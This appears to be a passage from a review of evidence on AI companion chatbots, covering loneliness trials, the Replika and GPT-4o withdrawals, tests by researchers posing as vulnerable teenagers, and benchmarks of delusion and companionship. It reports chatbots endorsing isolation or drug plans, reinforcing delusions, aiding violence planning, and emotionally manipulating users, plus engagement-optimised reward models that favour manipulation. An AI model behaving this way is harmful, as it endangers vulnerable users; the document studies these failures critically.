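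Five readers found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' individual messages. They saw signs of harm in 10.5% of the conversations, or about 12. Most people who showed some sign of overreliance therefore showed no visible harm, and a company that intervened at every such sign would often do so needlessly. However, the readers could only recognise harm that users mentioned in the chat, and someone who had stopped seeing friends might never have told the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to repeated, worsening patterns, with stronger measures as the signs accumulate.

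### Harms that users blame on companies

Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for four months to five years. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Nomi, while others had formed relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The interviewees complained about unwanted content and about companies changing or removing companions they had become attached to.

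Some users also said that safety features had hurt them by stigmatising the people they were supposed to protect. For example, a crisis message that interrupts someone talking about an old bereavement may come across as a judgement that they are ill, and they may stop talking about it. But the same interruption might have helped Juliana Peralta, who repeatedly told a Character.AI character that she intended to kill herself. Companies therefore have to consider both when and how a safeguard intervenes. These complaints are a reason to design safeguards better, but they don't show that users would be safer without them.

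The participants dealt with the risks mostly on their own, by setting limits, hiding the relationship from people who might mock it, and giving up on privacy. Knowing about the risks did not make them leave. They felt that companies avoided responsibility, and they wanted some rules but not a ban.

Eom and colleagues recruited twenty volunteers from Reddit communities for people who use AI companions, so the participants were unusually committed users who had thought a good deal about the subject. A sample this small cannot show how common these experiences are. Users also cannot see how a company trains or instructs its model, so their accounts are good evidence that a message or a change upset them, but weaker evidence of the company's reasons for it.

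### What users say they gain

Many users say companions help them. In the Stanford study, people described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, and one valued having somewhere to talk "free of judgment or trust issues". Others described excessive use, dependence and withdrawal from other people. Young people in the Gallup survey were less enthusiastic. In most countries, they were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low, although almost half of the Australians who had one rated it highly.

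These reports don't necessarily conflict with Folk and Dunn's results. Trials have found that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a short time, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. People who often turn to chatbots may still feel more isolated some months later. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if nothing else is available but are a poor replacement for a proper diet. Severely lonely people have the most to gain and perhaps the most to lose, but Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help them.

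In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. About 3% of them (30 people) said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. This is the most striking claim of benefit, but Replika ran on much older technology at the time of the survey, so the result is weak evidence about today's products. The survey also had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without a chatbot's help. Nor could it include anyone who had died after using the app.

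The students' accounts still deserve some weight, and so does Pierre's widow's view that he would be alive if he had never used Chai. They all knew the circumstances well, even if they could not be sure what effect the chatbot had.

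## Randomised trials and sudden product changes

Randomised trials avoid the self-selection that makes surveys hard to interpret, because people are assigned at random to use the chatbot or not. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 200 of them lonely, people chose for themselves, and half of the app's users were lonely, compared with 14% of everyone else. If they had been assigned by coin toss, each group of about 500 would have started with about 100 lonely people. If the app then ended the loneliness of a quarter of its lonely users, about 75 users (15%) would still be lonely, compared with about 100 non-users (20%), and the trial would correctly show that the app had helped.

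Random assignment also balances things that nobody measured, such as failing marriages. The balance weakens if many people drop out, or if researchers compare participants by their own choices during the trial, such as how long they chatted. A trial measures only the difference between its groups, so its result depends heavily on what the comparison group did.

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in the sample differ from one another. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

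### Relief in the minutes after a chat

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas, who also led the goodbye experiments, and three colleagues tested whether chatbots relieve loneliness. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
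| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion helped about as much as a stranger did. The small drop after YouTube could be due to chance. The groups were small because the team excluded just over half of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, but the results held when the team included them.

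In a second experiment, people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week with a companion built on GPT-4, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the chatbot, loneliness fell by an average of six points (0.20 standard deviations) during a session. After chatting, they were about five points less lonely than the control group. But loneliness fell over the week in both groups, so there is no clear sign that the relief built up from day to day. A larger share of people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), which would make the chatbot look better if those who disliked it were more likely to leave.

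*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a friendly stranger did. A stranger may be a low standard for comparison, although the human pairs had briefly met face to face first. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion reported better well-being than students who were not given the app.

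### Three to four weeks of daily use

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects people reported on their relationships. The Replika group had a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by the end. A stronger desire for company could be good or bad, since it might lead someone to call a friend or to open the app.

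Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Replika was apparently less habit-forming than the word game for these participants, who had not sought out a companion. People who download it because they want a partner may well respond differently.

With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the effect De Freitas's team found. Its results therefore make a large average effect unlikely but don't rule out a small one in either direction.

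The trial by MIT and OpenAI was much larger. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the time of year could explain both changes.

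The differences between the randomised groups were tiny. Voice users ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on a five-point scale. People given personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points less dependent.

Even these comparisons do not rest on randomisation alone, because the researchers adjusted them for how long people chatted, which the type of chatbot affected. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice 6.2. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day may be a keener user than someone who talks to one for the same time, so the adjustment can bring back differences between people that randomisation had removed.

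The trial's best-known finding, that heavier users fared worse, is a correlation. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, participants ended the month 0.03 points lonelier and 0.10 points more dependent, and socialised 0.05 points less. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting scores, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes, so growing loneliness may have led to longer chats.

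In the same trial, a month of daily chats about personal issues reduced people's preference for human support by 10.3% and increased their preference for AI support by 11.6% (*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, 2026). *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found no such shift when the conversations stayed impersonal.

Shi and colleagues also ran experiments in which people chose a human or an AI listener, then were randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally chosen a human.

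### Making a chatbot warmer or more flattering

Researchers can also test one feature of a chatbot by varying only that feature. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made Meta's Llama 3.1 joke, express feelings and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The team used five strengths, from −1 to +1.

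The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It randomised the strength of the vector, whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

On a 100-point scale, participants initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. The effect on attachment was more persistent. With the warm versions, people were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, felt 10 points better understood, and were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Their mood improved slightly more after each chat, but after a month their emotional health was no different (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The narrow interval rules out all but very small average effects of warmth on emotional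 health.

Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, so a company would not need an extreme design to encourage attachment.

The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The pattern comes from questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis, but it shows how a product can keep people coming back without pleasing them more.

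The warm versions also increased people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points. The shift was small in these ordinary volunteers, but the same belief was central to the delusions of Jonathan Gavalas and Alexander Taylor.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery in a similar way. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations). They spent as much time with other people as before, but by the end they were almost as likely to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends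 and family.

### Two weeks without AI

Chatbots are now so common that it may be easier to take them away from users than to find people who have never used one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw other people in person more often. Their general well-being did not change significantly. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial.

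Most of these people were not using ChatGPT for company, and 84% used it most often for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact by answering questions people would otherwise ask each other. But participants knew what they had given up, which could have influenced their answers. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%).

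### Why the trials disagree

These trials variously found that chatbots reduce loneliness, increase it or make no difference. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the trials compared and when participants reported how they felt.

| Trial | Comparison | When people rated their loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Chatbot or no chatbot, 7 days | Just after chatting | Lower with the chatbot |
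| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games, 21 days | Weekly | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot, 4 weeks | Before and after the month | No clear difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Five times over the study | Lower after 14 days without AI |

The clearest benefit appeared in the only trial that questioned people within minutes of a chat. A conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without changing how lonely they are that month. The findings on attachment and preference also fit this, because people may well return to something that gives brief relief, whether or not it helps in the long run.

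Participants in the trials also used the chatbots relatively little. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. "Alice", the woman who began hearing the voices of her storytelling characters, had been spending eight to ten hours a day with them. The trials don't show whether that much use has stronger versions of the same effects or different ones.

None of the main trials lasted longer than four weeks, while many people use companion chatbots for years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being, but the study was not randomised and only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned.

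The volunteers also differed from the people who choose these products. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. A chatbot may have no effect on someone with plenty of friends and little interest in it, but still help or harm an isolated person who wants one. There is little evidence on older people, another vulnerable group. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a review that also covered robots, could combine only three trials on loneliness, with 95 people in each group. The combined result was compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a very large harm.

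### Why trials miss rare harms

Trials of this size are almost useless for studying suicide. At the rate used earlier, 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of suicides among 1,000 people in four weeks is:

1,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 × 28 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.007

Researchers would have to run about 145 such trials before they could expect one death, or two if a chatbot doubled the risk. To detect a doubling reliably, they would need about 260,000 people in each group for a year, and they would then be comparing roughly 23 deaths with 47.

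Rare harms can also go unnoticed in an average. If a chatbot made one person in 1,000 psychotic and slightly cheered up the other 999, its average effect on well-being would probably look positive. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is sensible for studying loneliness but is little help in identifying the worst outcome for any one person.

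A trial without serious incidents doesn't show that a product is safe, either. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button, and people used it only to report technical problems. When none of *n* people suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For the 1,996 people who used the chatbot in that trial, that rate is about one in 665, which would mean about 30,000 people harmed in an app with 20 million users.

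The people most at risk are also largely missing from these trials. The main trials all recruited adults, mostly through websites that pay people to take part in research. Ethics boards, which must approve research on people, weigh the danger to participants against what researchers might learn. A board would be very unlikely to let researchers assign a suicidal 14-year-old to a chatbot suspected of encouraging suicide. Children need extra protection, and someone having a psychotic episode may be unable to give meaningful consent.

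Guingrich and Graziano did include people with mental health conditions, and classed 31 of their Replika users as more vulnerable based on measures such as loneliness and self-esteem. These users did not report larger social effects than the others, but 31 people are too few to establish whether vulnerable users are affected more.

Researchers also make the chatbots in their trials safer than the products they are trying to understand. Kirk's team monitored participants' welfare throughout, and De Freitas's team used software to remove explicit messages before they reached the model. These are proper precautions, but they mean the trials test supervised use by fairly healthy adults. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, concludes that researchers have documented dependence and chatbots replacing human contact in some groups of users, but have not yet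 measured how often chatbots cause these harms in the wider population.

### When Replika and ChatGPT changed

Sudden product changes provide evidence about people who are already deeply attached to a chatbot. When a company changes a chatbot for everyone on the same day, the timing doesn't depend on any one user's mood, so a wave of distress straight afterwards is probably a reaction to the change. Researchers call this a natural experiment. It provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial because there is usually no similar group of users whose chatbot stayed the same.

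In February 2023 Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika. At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Users wrote that their partners had turned cold overnight or seemed to have died, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

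De Freitas and three colleagues studied the episode in a 2024 working paper, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. They found that users who felt their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. This helps explain why losing one feature upset people so much, since to many users the change seemed to have replaced a partner.

Complaints of sexual harassment by Replika also fell after the restrictions, so the change probably protected some users and hurt others. Counting only the complaints or only the grief would give a misleading picture of its effects.

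OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users said they had lost a friend or partner. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and Sam Altman said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people.

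Huiqian Lai, a researcher who analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, found that some people had built their work around the model while others were attached to it as a companion. Both groups were angry that they had been given no choice. Adam Raine had also used GPT-4o, and most of the delusional chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied came from it. Users' devotion to a model is therefore poor evidence that it is good for them.

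Some users try to get their companion back. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), based on interviews, a survey and Reddit posts, reports that people made more effort to steer their companion's behaviour after what it calls "destructive AI model updates". This fits Kirk's trial, where sadness about the conversations ending rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. These were ordinary volunteers who had chatted for a few minutes a day for a month, so it is not surprising that people who had spent years with a companion took its loss much harder.

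The reactions to Replika and GPT-4o are good evidence that users become attached to chatbots and that ending the attachment abruptly causes distress, but much weaker evidence of lasting harm. The posts come mostly from people who were upset, and they seldom show how the writer felt three months later. Some users may even have been better off after the change, as the people who gave up AI in Zhao's trial were on average. But those participants had agreed to stop, were paid for it and knew they would get ChatGPT back.

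Companies will sometimes have to withdraw a chatbot or a feature because it is dangerous, as Character.AI did when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. They could learn how to make withdrawals less harmful by randomly giving some users a longer wind-down than others, unless the danger was so urgent that everyone had to stop at once.

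## Tests by researchers posing as vulnerable users

A researcher or a second language model can play a distressed teenager or a person with delusions, and raters can score the chatbot's replies. This avoids putting a real user at risk and lets testers present the same problem to every product. Comparing the results helps show whether companion chatbots fail more often than general assistants, a question the lawsuits left open. However, the tests cannot show what a vulnerable person would have done after reading a reply.

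### Companion chatbots against general assistants

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One researcher played teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use, in scenarios the team adapted from medical training cases. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each. They scored empathy, clarity and clinical appropriateness on three-point scales, and recorded whether the chatbot recognised that the teenager needed further care and whether it referred them to a specific resource. The table counts only top ratings and "yes" answers.

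| | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Easy to understand | 71% | 97% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The companions did worse than the assistants on every measure, even empathy, which is much of what their makers sell. Product type may not be the only reason. The median assistant had about 152 million visits a month, compared with 1.8 million for the median companion, so the assistants' makers probably had far more money for safety work. Nine of the 15 companions were also officially for adults only, although only five had any age check, which could be as simple as asking for a birth date.

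Referring users to a crisis line is also a minimal standard for a chatbot. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff at the American helpline Crisis Text Line, cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None of them had contacted a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

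In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested whether ten chatbots would endorse bad ideas. Clark posed as three troubled teenagers, each with two proposals, and counted an endorsement only if the chatbot explicitly supported the proposal. Clark reports 19 endorsements out of 60 (32%), although the paper's tables add up to 20. Nomi endorsed five of the six proposals and Replika three. ChatGPT and Gemini, which Clark had asked to act as therapists, endorsed one each. Of two "therapist" characters on Character.AI, one endorsed one proposal and the other endorsed three.

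The overall rate depends heavily on which proposals Clark chose. Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without talking to another human, while none supported a manic boy's wish to try cocaine. Without the girl's plan, the rate falls to 22%.

Three chatbots also supported the same girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently failing to detect that she meant suicide. All ten responded firmly when a teenager mentioned suicide openly. Zuromski and colleagues found the same pattern in other studies, with chatbots responding better when the danger is obvious than when someone hints at it or reveals it gradually, as teenagers often do. Sewell Setzer's last messages to his Character.AI companion also hinted at suicide without naming it.

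General assistants can look worse than companions when testers count other failures, such as giving practical help with violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected 720 replies from ten chatbots to users who seemed to be planning attacks, according to Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity gave practical help in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%. Character.AI stood out for actively encouraging violence, which it did seven times. In the lawsuits, practical help also came mostly from the assistants.

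The assistants did better in emergencies, but that doesn't make them safe for teenagers with less obvious problems. Common Sense Media's *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* (November 2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but that all four still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions and respond well to them.

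### Longer tests of single products

Campaign and consumer groups have mostly tested fewer products for longer. In April 2025 Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) gave Character.AI its worst rating, "Unacceptable". Working with a Stanford mental health lab, the group judged the app against eight principles and found the risk unacceptable on three: keeping children safe, being effective and supporting human connection. The testers looked for the kinds of harm researchers had already found in Replika users' screenshots.

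The app refused many of the prompts sent from teenage accounts, but for some testers the safeguards seemed to stop working in voice mode. In one voice conversation, a character agreed to sexual roleplay with a tester who had said they were 14. The rating is a judgement that also draws on lawsuits and press reports, not a measured failure rate.

Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, which covers companion apps as a group, adds some evidence on isolation. When testers said their friends were worried about how much they used the app, the companions discouraged them from listening to those friends. The court records contained little direct evidence of this behaviour.

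ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) counted harmful replies. Adult researchers played five children aged 12 to 15 and spent about 50 hours talking to 50 popular characters on Character.AI. They recorded 669 harmful replies, or one about every four and a half minutes:

| Kind of harm | Replies |
|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation and grooming | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation | 173 |
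| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

These figures don't show what share of all replies were harmful, because the groups counted only the harmful ones. The researchers also dropped 24 of the characters for showing too little initiative in a 15-minute chat, and spent the remaining time with the other 26. Those livelier characters may have been more likely to write something harmful, but they may also be the ones children prefer.

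SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, tested three products over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. The testers had unscripted conversations of about half an hour, so each chatbot had time to gather information about its user.

"Mark", who wanted a girlfriend, used Replika. Although he had chosen the "friend" setting, the chatbot began to flirt and suggest dates without being asked. When he said he sometimes wanted to hit women, it expressed sympathy for his feelings and did not object. As soon as he mentioned suicide, its replies became distant and it sent helpline details. "Maya" told a "therapist" on Character.AI about domestic violence. The character recognised the abuse, but its replies became no more urgent when she said a child was involved. "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI, which refused all romance and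 repeatedly referred her to trusted adults and crisis services.

My AI did best, but researchers tested each product with only one persona. Snapchat may apply stricter settings to minors, and a flirtatious adult might have received different responses. The tests are more useful for comparing how one product responds to different problems than for comparing products. Replika, for example, had a fixed procedure for responding to mentions of suicide but apparently nothing similar for violence against a partner.

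### Automated benchmarks

Human testers are slow, so researchers have begun using one model to play the user and another to score the replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 cases in which a delusion grows over 12 turns, and scores whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, enables harm or suggests getting help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) bases its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts. *INTIMA* (2025) classifies replies by whether they encourage attachment to the chatbot, maintain boundaries or do neither.

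*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 28 models provide everyday companionship. A model trained on real conversations played 500 users, who revealed more about themselves only if the chatbot earned their trust. After 20 turns, three other models rated the chatbot on ten skills, such as recognising emotions and challenging the user when necessary.

GPT-5.5 (8.27), Claude Opus 4.8 (8.24) and GPT-5.4 (8.21) scored highest in English on a ten-point scale, with no clear difference between them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The three models designed for roleplay came 24th, 26th and 28th. GPT-4o, which some users had campaigned to keep, came 27th with 5.83. The most common failing was offering warmth, such as empty encouragement, instead of real support. Liu and colleagues excluded minors and acute crises, so a good score is not evidence that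 a model is safe for vulnerable users.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 extracts, mostly of about 20 messages, from the real chats of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. After each of the person's messages, the tested model wrote its own reply, which GPT-5.1 scored. The test then continued with the original chatbot's reply, so every model was tested on the same conversations.

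| Model | Delusional replies | Romantic or similarly personal replies | Replies that facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86% | 67% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% | 36% | 7% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning version | 70% | 53% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 11% | under 1% |

The original chatbots' figures are a misleading baseline because Moore and colleagues deliberately chose extracts in which those chatbots had behaved badly. Almost any new set of replies would look better, as GPT-4o's did when it was tested again. GPT-5.4 still did much better than GPT-4o did in that second test, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 63% of the relevant replies.

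Both benchmarks test models directly, without the personas, filters and memory that companies add. The scores therefore don't measure how Character.AI or Replika would respond to the same users.

### Why single replies understate the risk

According to Zuromski and colleagues, most studies of how chatbots respond to suicide risk score the reply to a single message. A chatbot can pass such a test and still fail later in the conversation. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a study by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. One researcher, posing as an adult unhappy with their antidepressant, had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

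Two of the five eventually gave the user a plan for coming off the medication, although both had earlier advised involving a doctor. Both would have passed a test that ended with the first question about medication. At the 56th message, the psychiatrist character warned against stopping, and it was still recommending professional help about 35 messages later. By about the 150th, it said it was proud of the user for wanting to stop and had begun to plan how. One of the therapist characters gave the user a plan after about 100 messages, then said, "Forget the professional advice for a moment".

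Long conversations also give rare failures more chances to happen. Suppose that each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful and that the replies are independent, meaning that one harmful reply makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 300 replies in a conversation are harmless is 0.995 multiplied by itself 300 times, so the chance of at least one harmful reply is:

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

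A chatbot whose replies are safe 99.5% of the time would send at least one harmful reply to 78% of people who received 300 replies. A tester who read only 20 replies would find nothing wrong about 90% of the time. Three hundred replies is not many for a heavy user. The people whose delusional chats Moore and colleagues collected had received an average of about 9,000.

The replies aren't independent. The model receives much of the earlier conversation with each new message, so one harmful reply can make the next more likely. The persona and the user's problems also usually stay the same. Harmful replies may therefore be concentrated in a few conversations. If half the replies were harmful in 1% of conversations and none were in the rest, the average would still be 0.5% per reply, but only about 1% of users would receive any harmful replies, about 150 each. The 78% figure would then greatly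 overstate how many people were affected and understate how badly each of them was affected.

The risk can also grow as a conversation continues. In *DelusionEval*, adding 350 earlier messages to the extracts raised the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% for each of the first 100 replies, 0.5% for each of the next 100 and 2% for each of the last 100. Someone who tested only the first 100 would predict a 26% chance of at least one harmful reply in 300, but the true chance would be about 93%.

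Researchers therefore need to test whole conversations and report how many contained a harmful reply, how many such replies there were and when they appeared. These measures would still miss some harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that safety tests mostly check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but a chatbot can also strengthen overreliance by repeatedly encouraging someone to withdraw from other people. Each message might seem harmless to a rater who read it in isolation.

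### Did the testers provoke the failures, and do they still happen?

Companies sometimes attribute bad results to misuse. Nomi has condemned "inappropriate usage" of its app and said it keeps strengthening its defences, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025). Some tests are open to this objection. Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position. Several of the chatbots raised concerns before giving in. ParentsTogether's researchers sometimes brought up sensitive subjects to see what would happen. Failure rates from such tests probably don't apply to a typical user's conversations.

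But a manic teenager who wants approval may well press for it too, and Replika flirted with Mark without being provoked. The objection is weakest against *DelusionEval*, because its user messages came from people who were really in trouble.

Another objection is that products change before the results appear. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s after the tests with child accounts, so those results no longer apply to what it offers users it knows are minors. In October 2026, Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky's attorney general had described but could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). That may reflect the company's new safeguards, but one reporter could easily miss a rare failure.

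An old test is still good evidence of how a product treated people at the time, which is often what matters in a lawsuit. It is weaker evidence about the current version, but a newer model isn't necessarily safer. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave delusional replies about 50% of the time, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Only repeated testing can show whether an update made a chatbot better or worse.

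Automated benchmarks make repeated testing much cheaper, but they can also go out of date. Zuromski and colleagues report that the latest models get almost perfect scores on some benchmarks, so those benchmarks no longer distinguish between the models. Companies may also train their models to do well on a public test. Testers will need to keep writing new cases, especially ones where the danger emerges slowly.

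## Experiments on what makes models respond this way

Testing a finished chatbot can show that it encouraged a delusion, but seldom why. Researchers experimenting on the models themselves have tested four main explanations: training for engagement, training on users' approval, training for warmth, and drift during emotional conversations. Roleplay adds another pressure because the instruction to stay in character can conflict with a model's safety training.

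Only Chai and OpenAI have reported results from real users. In the other experiments, researchers either had language models play the users or asked the tested models fixed questions. Many of the tested models were much smaller than today's commercial ones.

### Rewarding longer conversations

Companies rarely publish how they optimise for engagement, but Chai did in March 2023, the month La Libre reported Pierre's death. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make people talk longer and come back more often, which they saw as the main goal for a chatbot built to entertain. They started with GPT-J, a freely available model that is small by current standards, and fine-tuned it on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

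They then trained a reward model, which scores replies. They trained it on the app's own logs, so nobody had to judge replies by hand. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages after it, and as bad otherwise. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

Chai tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days. Two of the models factored in whether users pressed the button to get a different reply. The changes below are relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

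| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have returned on day 30, about 130 would have returned with the best version. In other tests, conversations were up to 70% longer. Because Chai compared groups of real users at the same time, these results are strong evidence that choosing replies this way changes how much people use an app. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether choosing replies this way made users happier or lonelier.

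The scoring rule would mark a reply as bad if it persuaded someone to go to bed or ring a friend, because such a reply would usually come near the end of a conversation. It would also mark a reply that started a quarrel as good if the user argued back. The rule would favour manipulation even if nobody at Chai wanted it, and would reward messages like the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

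The results also suggest that companies that want returning customers have some reason not to make conversations as long as possible, because the version that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back.

### Training on users' approval

People can give a thumbs-up to flattery and bad advice, though a thumbs-up seems a better signal than a long conversation because it at least expresses the user's opinion. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users approve of such replies. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 with reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely if they earn a high reward. The reward was feedback from users simulated by other language models.

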